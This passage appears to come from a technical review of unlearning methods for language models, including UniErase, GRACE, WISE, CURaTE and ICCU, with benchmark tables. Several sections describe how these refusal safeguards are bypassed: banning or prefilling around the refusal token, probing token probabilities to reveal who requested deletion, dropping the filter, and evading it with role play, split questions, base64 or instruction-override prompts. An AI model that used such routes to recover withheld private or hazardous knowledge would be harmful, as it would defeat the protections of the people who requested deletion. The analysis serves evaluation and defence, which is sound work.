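Yu and colleagues also drew on safety research, which had found that the opening of a reply strongly affects what follows. Once a model begins to refuse a harmful request, or to comply with it, it usually continues to do so. Their method relies on the first token to determine the whole reply.

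### Training the token

A model stores one vector for each vocabulary item in its embedding matrix, which it uses to read tokens, and another in its unembedding matrix, which it uses to write them. If $h$ is the hidden state after the last layer and $u_w$ is the unembedding vector of token $w$, the probability that the next token is [UNL] is

$$p(\text{[UNL]}) = \frac{\exp(u\cdot h)}{\sum_w \exp(u_w\cdot h)}$$

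where $u$ is the unembedding vector of [UNL] and the sum includes every token. Yu and colleagues add one row to each matrix, $e$ for reading [UNL] and $u$ for writing it. They train only these rows and keep the rest of the model fixed.

The simplest objective places [UNL] after a targeted question $q$ and trains the model to continue with a refusal $a$, drawn from a collection of stock phrases:

$$\min_{e}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(a\mid q,\text{[UNL]})\right]$$

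This is close to soft prompting, with the learned vector after the question instead of before it. It trains the model to respond to [UNL] but not to produce it, which the later edit requires. Yu and colleagues therefore ask for a second [UNL] at the end of the refusal:

$$\min_{e,u}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(a\mid q,\text{[UNL]}) - \log p(\text{[UNL]}\mid q,\text{[UNL]},a)\right]$$

The first term makes a refusal likely after the token. The second makes the token likely after the refusal, which gives $u$ a useful value.

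Training $e$ and $u$ separately caused a serious fault. Even before any edit, the model wrote [UNL] in 98% of its replies to the targeted questions and 99% of its replies to questions about real people outside the forget set. Asked when the guitarist Eddie Van Halen was born, the model gave a date, wrote [UNL], and then said it was not aware of that information. The loss does not discourage this, because every training example already contains [UNL] and a refusal. A vector $u$ that matches the hidden state at the end of any complete sentence would satisfy the second term just as well as one that matches only the end of a refusal.

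Yu and colleagues solved the problem by making the two rows equal, $e = u$. With this change, no replies to either set of questions contained [UNL] before the edit. The shared vector has to work as both an input and an output, which probably makes it less able to match the end of every sentence.

Yu and colleagues trained the faulty version only on questions about invented authors, yet it also triggered a refusal after a question about a real musician, which suggests that the token is not specific to the topic it was trained on. If the corrected token behaves the same way, [UNL] carries no information about what the model should forget, and the edit alone determines which questions lead to a refusal. Yu and colleagues do not say how well a token trained on one forget set works for another.

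### Keeping the token working after the edit

Adding a chat template, the fixed text that a chat system puts around each message, could stop [UNL] from triggering a refusal. During the first stage of training, [UNL] comes directly after the question, but in a chat, a marker that opens the assistant's turn stands between them. Yu and colleagues therefore continue training on a mixture of plain questions and questions in the template.

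The other change is the edit itself, which alters the weights after the token's training has finished. To prepare for it, Yu and colleagues disturb the down-projection matrices during a last stage of training:

$$W \leftarrow W + \alpha f(W)$$

Here $f$ produces the disturbance and $\alpha$ sets its size. The aim is a vector that still triggers a refusal when the surrounding weights change slightly. The three stages take five, three and two passes through the forget set. When the forget set is very small, Yu and colleagues add other data, because a token trained on one question would be unreliable.

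They call the disturbance adversarial, but they do not choose it to defeat the token. Their stated setting for $f$ is a normal distribution whose mean is the average size of the weights and whose variance is zero. Taken literally, this adds the same number $c$ to every weight, which shifts every entry of the output for a key $k$ by $c\sum_i k_i$. A closed-form edit instead changes the output strongly for the targeted keys and, ideally, very little for others. The mean and variance may have been swapped by mistake. Even then, random noise would be only a rough substitute for a real edit, and training the token on weights from a trial edit would be closer to one.

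### The edit that produces the token

The edit follows the usual closed-form procedure with [UNL] as the new object, so the editor searches for a value that makes [UNL] the most likely next token after each targeted question. Yu and colleagues use AlphaEdit's null-space version in their experiments. One version of their appendix includes AlphaEdit's term for protecting earlier edits and another omits it, so it is unclear whether their method protects earlier refusals during later edits.

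The edit changes the down-projection matrices in layers 4 to 8, spreading the update across them as MEMIT does. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of these matrices has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or 58.7 million weights. The five together contain 293.6 million weights, or 3.66% of the model's 8.03 billion. The new vector adds only 4,096 trained numbers.

The 3.66% figure includes every weight that the edit can change, so it is the same for one question as for 400. For a single question, the change to each matrix has rank one, so 92,160 numbers are enough to specify the edit across the five layers. That is about 0.001% of the number of weights in the model.

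### One question from input to refusal

One of TOFU's questions asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956. The correct answer ends with the invented name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After an edit for this one question, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replies, "That's beyond my current knowledge base."

1. The model turns the question and the surrounding chat template into embeddings. The first layers process them as before, since the edit starts at layer 4.
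2. In layers 4 to 8, the last token of the subject produces the key that the editor targeted. The changed matrices return new values for it, and by layer 8 the hidden state at that token is close to the one the editor searched for.
3. Attention in the later layers carries this information to the end of the prompt. The final hidden state there now has a larger dot product with the vector for [UNL] than with the vector for any other token.
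4. The model therefore writes [UNL] as the first token of its reply.
5. The vector for [UNL] becomes part of the input for the next step, and its training makes a refusal the likely continuation.
6. The model writes the refusal one token at a time, probably followed by another [UNL], and stops. The software can hide [UNL] from the user.

Because the question does not name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the natural choice of subject is the phrase describing an author born in that city on that date. The key then comes from the end of the date. A question that names him, such as one about his parents, produces a different key, so this edit should leave the model's answer to it almost unchanged. That is the right result for a request covering one question. To make the model forget the author altogether, the developer would have to include both kinds of question.

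Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the refusals do not fit the question naturally, because the token produces the same stock phrases whatever the user asks. They also found that the probability of reaching [UNL] seems to fall as a single edit covers more facts. This is plausible given the least-squares formula, because the same matrices must fit more keys.

A small fall in that probability can matter if a user asks repeatedly. Chat systems usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so a model that assigns [UNL] a probability of 0.99 begins one reply in a hundred with another token. The chance that at least one of 20 replies begins without [UNL] is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%. This chance is 88% if the model assigns [UNL] a probability of 0.9, and 2% if it assigns 0.999. A reply that begins without [UNL] need not contain the old answer, but it lacks the token that would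 trigger a refusal.

### What the edit leaves in the weights

UniErase puts a token in front of the old answer instead of directly overwriting it. As in other closed-form edits, the search for the new value includes no penalty for the old answer, and here it covers only the first position of the reply. In the Kuwait example, the original answer begins with "The full name of" and gives the name later in the sentence. To change the reply, the edit has to make [UNL] more likely than "The", which reveals nothing.

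Much of the old association therefore probably survives in the edited model. Suppose that, after an edit, [UNL] has a probability of 0.98 as the first token, "The" has 0.015 and all other tokens together have 0.005. Someone who controls how the model generates text can forbid [UNL]. The remaining probabilities then grow in proportion, and "The" rises to $0.015/0.02 = 0.75$. These numbers are illustrative, but the same calculation applies to any token that the edit ranks below [UNL] but does not suppress. A user who can write the first words of the reply could also bypass [UNL] by starting with "The full name of the author is". The safety research behind the method points to this weakness, because a reply that begins by complying tends to continue that way.

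The inference could be wrong, because the edit might also make the name harder to produce. It changes the hidden state at the subject, and later layers use that state for the whole reply. UniErase differs from a soft prompt in that removing the [UNL] row from the vocabulary does not undo the changes in layers 4 to 8. Recovering the exact original model would require a copy of the old weights.

Yu and colleagues provide only weak evidence on this point. They report that after the token is trained, the model still answers the targeted questions normally when [UNL] is absent, so that stage removes nothing by itself. After the edit, they measure forgetting mainly with Yuan and colleagues' forget efficacy, which was 79.4 out of 100 when the model had to forget 400 questions at once. That score is 100 minus the average of five measures. Two of these, the probability and the truth ratio, bypass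 the token because they are based on the probability the model assigns to an answer placed directly after the question, with no [UNL] in between.

The average does not show the results of these two measures separately. A forget efficacy of 79.4 means that the five measures averaged about 0.21. A model that always refused would get that average if word overlap, similarity of meaning and logical support were close to zero and the probability and truth-ratio measures were both about 0.5, or if all five were moderately low. The first case would mean that the old answers were still fairly likely even though the model produced the token instead, much as Hossain and Kagal found after gradient-based refusal training. Reporting the probability separately would help distinguish the two cases, as would blocking [UNL] and asking the questions again.

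The token may also reveal which people asked to have private facts removed, even if the model withholds the facts themselves. Some programming interfaces show users the probabilities of possible next tokens, and Liu and colleagues consider attackers who have this access. If an interface for a UniErase model showed these probabilities, a user could test one name after another and see where the probability of [UNL] jumps.

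## Edits stored outside the original weights

UniErase and the closed-form editors write each request into matrices that the model also uses for everything else. Other methods leave those matrices unchanged and keep the edits in a side memory, a prompt or a separate filter. Researchers first built such systems to correct facts over long streams of edits. Two systems from 2026 apply the idea to deletion requests.

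### GRACE: a codebook of hidden states

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a codebook to one layer of a model. Each entry holds a key, a radius and a value. The key here is the hidden state that enters the layer when the model reads the edited question, and the value is a vector that replaces the layer's output. For an incoming hidden state $h$, let $k_i$ be the nearest key, $\epsilon_i$ its radius and $v_i$ its value. The layer then returns

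$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \lVert h-k_i\rVert < \epsilon_i\\ f(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the original layer. To find $v_i$, the editor runs 100 steps of gradient descent with the model's weights frozen.

A new edit far from all existing keys gets its own entry with a default radius. If it is close to an existing key with the same target answer, the editor enlarges that key's radius. If the target answers differ, the editor adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

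These rules make the choice of refusal important for unlearning. If every request has the same refusal as its target, nearby requests can enlarge one another's radii but never shrink them, because the questions that the model should still answer never enter the codebook. If each request has a different stock refusal, nearby requests shrink one another's radii, and the edits may then miss rewordings.

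Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model (T5, 60 million weights) using only 137 keys in the codebook. The model scored 0.96 on the edited questions, and its score on its original test fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. Corrections with long answers share keys much less often. Correcting 1,392 invented sentences in GPT-2 XL took 1,341 keys because almost every sentence had its own target.

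An operator can undo an edit by deleting its entry. In a model the size of Llama-2-7B, with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, an entry takes 8,193 numbers. A million separate entries would hold more numbers than the model has weights.

### WISE: a copied matrix and a router

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, store edits in a copy of one down-projection matrix, usually in a mid-to-late layer. They train the copy $W'$ by gradient descent and leave the original $W$ unchanged. If $k(x)$ is the vector entering the matrix for question $x$, the router measures how much the edits would change the output:

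$$r(x) = \lVert (W'-W)\,k(x)\rVert$$

The model uses $W'$ if $r(x)$ exceeds a threshold and $W$ otherwise. The threshold is the smallest value of $r$ among the edited questions. A closed-form editor is designed to make the change zero for retained keys, whereas WISE only has to make it small enough that the router selects $W$.

Training has to separate the two groups of questions for this to work. For an edited question $x_e$ and an unrelated one $x_i$, Wang and colleagues therefore add the following loss to the ordinary training loss on the new answer:

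$$\max(0,\,r(x_i)-\alpha) + \max(0,\,\beta-r(x_e)) + \max(0,\,\gamma-(r(x_e)-r(x_i)))$$

The first term pushes $r$ below $\alpha$ for unrelated questions, the second pushes it above $\beta$ for edited ones, and the third keeps a gap of at least $\gamma$ between them.

Many edits in one matrix can still overwrite one another, so Wang and colleagues divide them into groups, or shards, and train a separate copy of the matrix on each. Only a random subset of the weights in each copy can change. With two copies and 20% of the weights trainable in each, about 4% are trainable in both. The editor then merges the copies by dropping the least important changes, picking the dominant sign for each weight and averaging the changes that have that sign. A variant called WISE-Retrieve keeps several side memories and uses the one with the largest $r(x)$.

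Wang and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA-2-7B with short-answer questions from zsRE. MEMIT here makes its edits one after another.

| Method | Edited questions, 1 edit | Edited questions, 1,000 edits | Rephrased, 1 edit | Rephrased, 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers unchanged, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 99% | 93% | 36% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 98% | 77% | 92% | 72% | 100% |
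| MEMIT | 84% | 4% | 81% | 4% | 2% |

Both side memories prevent the collapse that MEMIT suffers, but GRACE mostly memorises the exact question. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hidden state at the last token represents a question's meaning poorly. If so, a user could often recover a "forgotten" answer from GRACE by rewording the question. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, GRACE left most of the targeted answers in place even when the questions were not reworded.

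WISE handles rewording much better but loses some edits as they accumulate. After 3,000 edits, WISE-Retrieve averaged 0.73 over the three measures, and it would have averaged 0.82 if the router had always picked the right memory. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in matching questions to edits. Removing the routing loss raised success on edited questions from 77% to 84% after 1,000 edits, but lowered the share of answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same from 100% to 72%.

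### When the model writes its own reply

High scores on these tests do not guarantee that an edit works in conversation. GRACE replaces the layer's output only at the last token of the prompt. The words of the reply pass through the original layer, and the edit affects them only through attention to that position. A single vector therefore has to produce the whole refusal. ROME had the same limitation when it failed on long answers.

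Hartvigsen and colleagues scored long corrections by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. This test gives the model the correct earlier words at every step, so it cannot detect a reply that goes wrong after its first few words. After 600 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE had a perplexity of 9.34 on long texts, compared with 3.12 for WISE (lower is better).

Software can skip the side memory that holds the edits, as it did in Hossain and Kagal's tests of WISE. Operators should therefore test complete replies from the deployed system.

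### Demonstrations and mixed requests

IKE places demonstrations before the user's question instead of adding a matrix. Some demonstrations state the new fact, some reword it, and others pair unrelated questions with their original answers. The model is then likely to continue the pattern.

A related method puts relabelled forget-set examples in the prompt. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) point out in *CURaTE* that this prompt has to grow with the number of requests unless the system selects only the relevant ones. They add that such methods generally perform poorly except with very large models.

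Corrections and deletions can also arrive in the same stream and conflict with each other. *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts* (2025) uses a knowledge codebook for both tasks and routes each input to the relevant memory module. The researchers first fine-tune Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on the material to be deleted and the outdated answers to be corrected, so that the models contain the old knowledge to be changed.

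On Mistral-7B, the gradient ascent baseline lowered word overlap with the right answers on the retain set from 0.56 to 0.11. A separate memory is meant to avoid this kind of damage.

### CURaTE: storing the request and refusing

CURaTE leaves the language model's internal calculations unchanged. Bae and colleagues use a separate embedder, a model with about 109 million weights, to turn each question into a vector. A deletion request adds the targeted question's vector to a store. When a user asks a question, the system finds its highest cosine similarity to any stored question. If that similarity reaches a threshold $\delta$, the system returns one of 229 stock refusals. Otherwise, the language model answers as usual.

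A standard embedder tends to confuse questions that share words but ask for different things. Bae and colleagues therefore fine-tune theirs before deployment on 18,000 pairs built from 6,000 ordinary questions. A third of the pairs are paraphrases. The rest are near misses, which look alike but have different answers. For a pair at cosine distance $d$, the loss is proportional to

$$y\,d^2 + (1-y)\max(0,\,0.5-d)^2$$

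where $y$ is 1 for paraphrases and 0 for near misses. It draws paraphrases together and pushes near misses at least 0.5 apart. When the researchers used random questions in place of the near misses, precision (the share of refusals that were correct) fell from 90% to 58%.

Unlike the filter for embedding-corrupted prompts, the embedder needs no training on the forget set, so the same embedder can handle every later request. CURaTE processed one round of requests in 0.04 seconds, compared with 323 seconds for UniErase, and its check added about 0.01 seconds to each question.

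The longest test covered deletion requests for 30 real people from RETURN, in ten rounds of three. For each person, the model had to forget ten facts and keep ten others. Closed-form edits are badly suited to such selective requests, but CURaTE compares whole questions. The test used paraphrases, since CURaTE would recognise the original wording automatically. The table shows how much the words in Qwen3-1.7B's answers overlapped with the right answers after the last round.

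| Questions | Original model | CURaTE | UniErase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to forget | 0.612 | 0.085 | 0.403 |
| Other facts about the same people, seen in training by methods that use a retain set | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.419 |
| Other facts about the same people, not seen in training | 0.577 | 0.560 | 0.403 |
| People who made no request | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.598 |

After the first round, CURaTE scored the same on retained facts as the original model. The small losses by the tenth round come from refusals, since the language model itself never changed. On TOFU, with 20 invented authors in three rounds, overlap on the forget set fell from 0.509 to 0.043 in Llama-2-7B, while scores on real authors and world facts stayed the same.

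### ICCU: refusal rules in plain language

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) replaces the stored questions with written rules. For each request, the system embeds the questions, clusters them and records the centre of each cluster. A language model then uses examples from each cluster to write one rule describing them, for example that the user wants detailed instructions for making hazardous chemical or biological agents. The operator can then discard the original questions.

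If a new question is far from every cluster centre, the model answers normally. Otherwise, a language model checks the question against the three nearest rules, and a match with any of them leads to a refusal.

The second check corrects many of the first check's errors. Pan and Wang tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and used MMLU as the material the model should keep. The full system refused 93% to 97% of the hazardous questions and 3.1% of the MMLU questions. MMLU refusals rose to 5.0% with only the distance check and to 27.4% with only the rules.

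They also ran 20 successive requests, each covering five of TOFU's invented authors. By the end, the system held 400 rules for 100 authors. No earlier request's refusal rate changed by more than 0.02, and the system wrongly refused 2% to 5% of questions about the other 100 authors. This is good evidence that later requests do not undo earlier ones, though all the requests were of one kind.

Readable rules let an auditor see what the system withholds and let an operator revoke a single request. But a rule precise enough to identify questions about a private person is likely to describe that person, so the list of rules could reveal who asked for deletion.

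### What happens as the store grows

Storing requests separately prevents them from overwriting one another, but a new request can still affect how the system handles unrelated questions. CURaTE refuses when the best match reaches the threshold, and adding an entry cannot lower the best match. Each new request can therefore turn an answer into a refusal, never the reverse. If an unrelated question had a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given entry, independently of the others, a store of a million entries would wrongly block 63% of unrelated questions. Real matches are not independent, so this example only illustrates how a rare error can become common.

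ICCU's distance threshold also can only increase. For each request, Pan and Wang find the distance that admits 95% of its questions, and they apply the largest such distance so far to all clusters. One request with loosely related questions therefore loosens the first check for every cluster, leaving more mistakes for the rules to catch.

The tests do not reach the scale at which this might matter most. CURaTE's largest forget set had about 2,400 questions, and Bae and colleagues acknowledge that a real service might receive thousands or millions of requests. They did measure search speed with a million entries. An exact search took 623 milliseconds per question. An approximate search took 115 milliseconds but found only about 79% of the ten nearest entries, so it could miss the entry that should trigger a refusal and let the user get the answer.

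### Missed matches and false refusals

Across its four benchmarks, CURaTE refused 93% of the paraphrased questions that it should have refused, so about one in 14 reached the unchanged model. One in ten of its refusals was a mistake. Performance fell most on questions that should have been answered but resembled ones to refuse. On questions written to resemble those in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, overlap with the right answers fell from 0.70 to 0.59, even though the unchanged model could still answer them.

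Deliberately disguising a question evades detection more effectively than paraphrasing it. On RETURN, with a threshold of 0.8, CURaTE caught 78% of questions wrapped in a role-play instruction and 41% of questions split into pieces. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised these figures to 96% and just over 65%. Bae and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 for their main RETURN tests, which would presumably let more disguised questions through. Encoding a question in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, mostly defeated detection.

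ICCU refused at least 94% of forget-set questions when attacked with role play or orders to ignore earlier instructions. These attacks are easier to catch than splitting or encoding because they leave the question intact. When Pan and Wang translated TOFU's questions into Chinese, ICCU still refused 91% to 98% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused around 30% of the questions it should have answered. In French, it refused at most 9% of these.

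### Knowledge left complete in the weights

Bae and colleagues call the goal of CURaTE behavioural unlearning, meaning that the system withholds the information without erasing it from the model. They leave out TOFU's truth ratio, which is computed from the model's probabilities, because CURaTE does not change those probabilities. CURaTE therefore does not meet the stricter goal of matching a model retrained without the information.

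Pan and Wang likewise acknowledge that the targeted knowledge stays in the weights, but reply that methods that change weights often suppress knowledge too, and that further training can bring it back. That criticism is fair, but recovering knowledge from a changed model takes some work. With CURaTE or ICCU, anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter. The same applies to GRACE, and to WISE if someone uses the original matrix.

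One version of ICCU has the model write an answer even when that answer is supposed to be forgotten. To avoid a second call to the model, the software prompts it for a single reply containing both the answer and a verdict on whether the rules apply. If the verdict is yes, the software replaces the answer with "I don't know". If the software can't read the verdict, it treats it as no and shows the answer. An operator who controls access to the model could change that default to a refusal, but a developer who releases the weights can't control whether anyone uses the filter.

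## Requests handled in one batch: edits against gradient unlearning

Two studies compare editing with gradient unlearning, each giving all its methods the same list of requests. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li and colleagues) tested five editors and four gradient methods on up to 100 questions and concluded that the best editors are strong competitors. Yu and colleagues tested UniErase against eight gradient methods on 400 questions and reported a much larger advantage for UniErase.

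### Real-world facts and invented contracts

Li and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on two unlearning tasks. The first was to forget 40 of TOFU's real-world facts, which the models had learned in their original training. The second was to forget the answers to 20 of the 400 PISTOL contract questions, which they had learned through fine-tuning. The editing methods replaced the old answers with stock refusals.

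The main score is word overlap with the right answers. Before unlearning, it was 0.82 for Llama-2 and 0.86 for Mistral on the real-world facts, and 1.00 for both on the contracts. Each cell in the table gives the overlap on the forget set, which should be low, followed by the overlap on the retain set, which should be high.

| Method | Llama-2, real facts | Mistral, real facts | Llama-2, contracts | Mistral, contracts |
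|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.08 / 0.34 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 / 0.01 | no result | 0.00 / 0.00 | no result |
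| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

ROME and MEMIT ruined the model in every setting with a reported result, and GRACE left most or all of the targeted answers in place. WISE and AlphaEdit also performed poorly in some settings, according to Li and colleagues' own table, although they write that the two methods "consistently perform well across all settings". On the contracts, AlphaEdit reduced the overlap for retained questions from 1.00 to 0.25 in Llama-2 and 0.12 in Mistral. WISE left much of the contract knowledge in Llama-2 and destroyed most of the retained real-world knowledge in Mistral.

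To rank the methods, Li and colleagues subtract the forget score from 1 and add the retain score. A perfect result is 2, while a model that forgets nothing or answers nothing scores about 1. AlphaEdit leads on Llama-2's real-world facts with 1.61, ahead of WISE with 1.48 and gradient difference with 1.32. In the other three settings, a gradient method leads:

- On Mistral's real-world facts, gradient difference scores 1.52 and AlphaEdit 1.40.
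- On Llama-2's contracts, DPO scores 1.68 and WISE, the best editor, 1.26.
- On Mistral's contracts, gradient difference scores 1.54 and WISE 1.31.

Li and colleagues chart this score for only the first and last of the four settings. They write that WISE and AlphaEdit outperform all the gradient methods on knowledge from the original training, which is true for Llama-2 but not for Mistral.

AlphaEdit did more damage to the models' remaining knowledge of the contracts when there were more requests. When the models had to forget 40 contract questions instead of 20, the retained overlap fell to 0.01 in Llama-2 and 0.02 in Mistral, compared with 0.80 and 0.63 for gradient difference. In Mistral, AlphaEdit also damaged knowledge outside the contracts, reducing the overlap on real-world facts to 0.02.

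### How far the lead on Llama-2 extends

Even on Llama-2's real-world facts, AlphaEdit's lead depends on the size of the forget set. Li and colleagues varied that size, with these combined scores:

| Method | 20 facts | 40 facts | 60 facts | 80 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| WISE | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| Gradient difference | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 1.60 |

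With 100 facts, gradient difference reached 1.78, higher than any score in the table. It receives more training when the forget set is larger, which may explain the improvement. The main comparison used 40 facts, where gradient difference happened to do worst.

On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit again had the best combined score on 40 real-world facts (1.33), but it left a forget-set overlap of 0.52. Gradient difference changed almost nothing, with overlaps of 0.97 on the forget set and 0.94 on the retain set. It seems more likely that the learning rate was too low for Llama-3.1 than that the method cannot make this model forget, since it worked on the other two.

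Li and colleagues took the learning rates for the gradient methods from the study that introduced PISTOL. Those settings suited the contracts, which may be one reason the gradient methods did better there. The editors mostly ran on their toolkit's default settings. To save computing power, Li and colleagues also reduced the sample from which MEMIT and AlphaEdit estimate the retained keys to 1,000, while ROME's developers used 100,000 keys. A smaller sample gives a less accurate estimate of what the edit must leave unchanged. The study compares methods at roughly their published settings, and better tuning could change the ranking in favor of either the editors or the gradient methods.

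Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient methods had another advantage. Gradient difference and KL minimisation trained on the retain set, while the editing methods did not use it. The formula they give for DPO also includes ordinary training on the retain set, so DPO probably had the same advantage.

### Reworded questions and tailored refusals

When GPT-4 reworded the 40 real-world questions for Llama-2, forget-set overlap rose least with AlphaEdit, from 0.08 to 0.14. It rose from 0.30 to 0.42 with gradient difference, from 0.36 to 0.52 with DPO and from 0.28 to 0.46 with WISE. A user could therefore recover a good deal more from these last three models by rewording the questions.

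AlphaEdit can score low on overlap with the right answer without producing a good refusal. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the edited model output "204 years ago", which counts as successful forgetting because it contains no part of the right answer.

To get better refusals, Li and colleagues had the model write one for each question before the edit. They gave it three examples, such as an apology for not knowing the author of *Harry Potter*, and told it to mention the people or things in the question and not to mislead. They then used these replies as the substitute answers in the edit.

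Twenty people aged 21 to 32, all with university degrees, rated the results on a scale from 1 to 5. Trustworthiness meant that a reply was safe and not misleading, and entailment meant that it still related to the question. The raters scored only replies that, in their judgment, showed the model had forgotten the fact.

| Method | Trustworthiness | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| WISE, stock refusals | 3.16 | 2.82 |
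| WISE, tailored refusals | 2.93 | 3.21 |
| AlphaEdit, stock refusals | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| AlphaEdit, tailored refusals | 2.01 | 2.12 |
| DPO | 2.56 | 2.38 |
| Gradient difference | 1.55 | 1.73 |

WISE came first on both measures. AlphaEdit was the best editor at forgetting on Llama-2, but even with tailored refusals it scored below DPO, a gradient method, and people trusted its replies less. The raters skipped replies that still gave the answer, so the scores don't measure how often each method produced a good refusal.

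Tailoring also affected how much the model forgot. With 20 questions to forget, AlphaEdit's overlap on reworded questions fell from 0.21 to 0.10, while its retain score dropped from 0.74 to 0.70. WISE improved slightly on reworded questions, from 0.56 to 0.48, but its overlap on the original wording rose from 0.26 to 0.46, so its more relevant refusals came with weaker forgetting of the questions it had edited.

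### Merging several questions into one edit

ROME and MEMIT failed in the main test because too many edits changed the weights too much. Unlearning can need fewer edits than ordinary editing because any number of forgotten questions can share one refusal, while each corrected fact needs its own new answer. Li and colleagues therefore joined several questions into a single text and made one edit for that text. The table gives the combined scores when Llama-2 had to forget 80 real-world facts.

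| Questions per edit | Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.005 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.400 | 1.632 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.622 | 1.646 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.539 | 1.481 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.179 | 1.240 |

Merging five questions into each edit brought two otherwise useless methods up to the level of AlphaEdit, which scored 1.636 without merging. Gradient difference scored 1.596 and DPO 1.123. The main text gives MEMIT's best score as 1.632 with five questions per edit, but the detailed results show that score for four questions and 1.646 for five. Either way, MEMIT's lead over gradient difference is small, and the lower figure puts it at 0.036, equivalent to about three of the 80 forgotten questions.

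The reason merging works is not obvious. A closed-form edit takes its key from one position in the text, and each question on its own should produce a different key. If the refusal still appears, the edit probably affects a wide range of similar questions, which would also explain why the retain score settled at around 0.7, below the original model's 0.82. With ten questions per edit, most of the answers came back, perhaps because one key could no longer represent so many different questions.

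With merging, the developer also has to collect several requests before making an edit, and cannot later undo one person's edit without affecting the others merged with it.

### UniErase on 400 questions

Yu and colleagues used a larger forget set and a newer model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on TOFU's invented authors. They had it forget 400 questions about 20 of them. The forgetting score is Yuan and colleagues' forget efficacy, on a scale of 0 to 100. The retention score averages six results, two for the other invented authors and the real-world facts, and four from tests of general knowledge (MMLU), trivia, programming and school mathematics. The balance score is the average of the forgetting and retention scores.

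| Method | Forgetting | Other invented authors | Retention average | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.95 | 86.34 | 72.25 | 41.60 |
| GA+GD | 58.29 | 27.47 | 57.38 | 57.83 |
| GA+KL | 62.91 | 0.00 | 47.49 | 55.20 |
| NPO+GD | 58.31 | 43.38 | 46.27 | 52.29 |
| NPO+KL | 59.24 | 31.73 | 49.49 | 54.37 |
| ME+GD | 78.01 | 41.92 | 40.83 | 59.42 |
| DPO+GD | 79.31 | 0.00 | 14.25 | 46.78 |
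| DPO+KL | 79.02 | 0.00 | 9.26 | 44.14 |
| IDK+AP | 58.42 | 78.03 | 67.22 | 62.82 |
| UniErase | 79.43 | 82.32 | 71.33 | 75.38 |

ME+GD trains the model towards random guessing on the forget set and trains it normally on the retain set. With UniErase, the model forgot as much as with the best gradient methods and kept almost all of its original abilities. IDK+AP was the only gradient method to come close on retention, but the model forgot much less with it.

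Two of the headline figures need correcting. The abstract says that UniErase outperforms the best-forgetting gradient method, DPO+GD, by about 4.01 times in model ability. UniErase's retention average of 71.33 is 5.0 times DPO+GD's 14.25, and 4.01 is the increase as a multiple of the baseline. DPO+GD is also easy to beat on retention, since it refused every mathematics problem. The text gives the balance score as 78.38, but the average of 79.43 and 71.33 is 75.38, as in the table.

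The general-ability scores of the gradient methods have a more serious problem. Yu and colleagues ran the same test on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and the baselines' scores are nearly identical to those for the 8-billion-weight model. For example, GA+GD scores 54.27 on programming and 75.36 on mathematics in both tables. Two different models are very unlikely to produce such similar results across eight methods and four tests, so at least one table probably contains wrong figures. If the error is in the table above, the baselines' retention averages and balance scores are unreliable. The forgetting scores and the scores on other invented authors differ between the two models, so they do not have this problem.

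UniErase did less well at protecting close neighbours when the knowledge was real. Yu and colleagues had the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget 400 questions about real people from RETURN:

| Method | Forgetting | Neighbouring knowledge | Retention average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.93 | 63.47 | 70.17 |
| IDK+AP | 47.67 | 57.56 | 67.10 |
| ME+GD | 60.75 | 31.44 | 44.41 |
| UniErase | 85.60 | 46.41 | 66.41 |

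UniErase lost about 27% of the neighbouring score here, compared with 5% on the invented authors. This barely affects the retention average, because neighbouring knowledge is only one of its five components in this test. The case for UniErase is still strong, since it made the model forget far more than IDK+AP did and left general knowledge and mathematics almost untouched. But someone mainly concerned about accidental damage to information about similar people might prefer IDK+AP.

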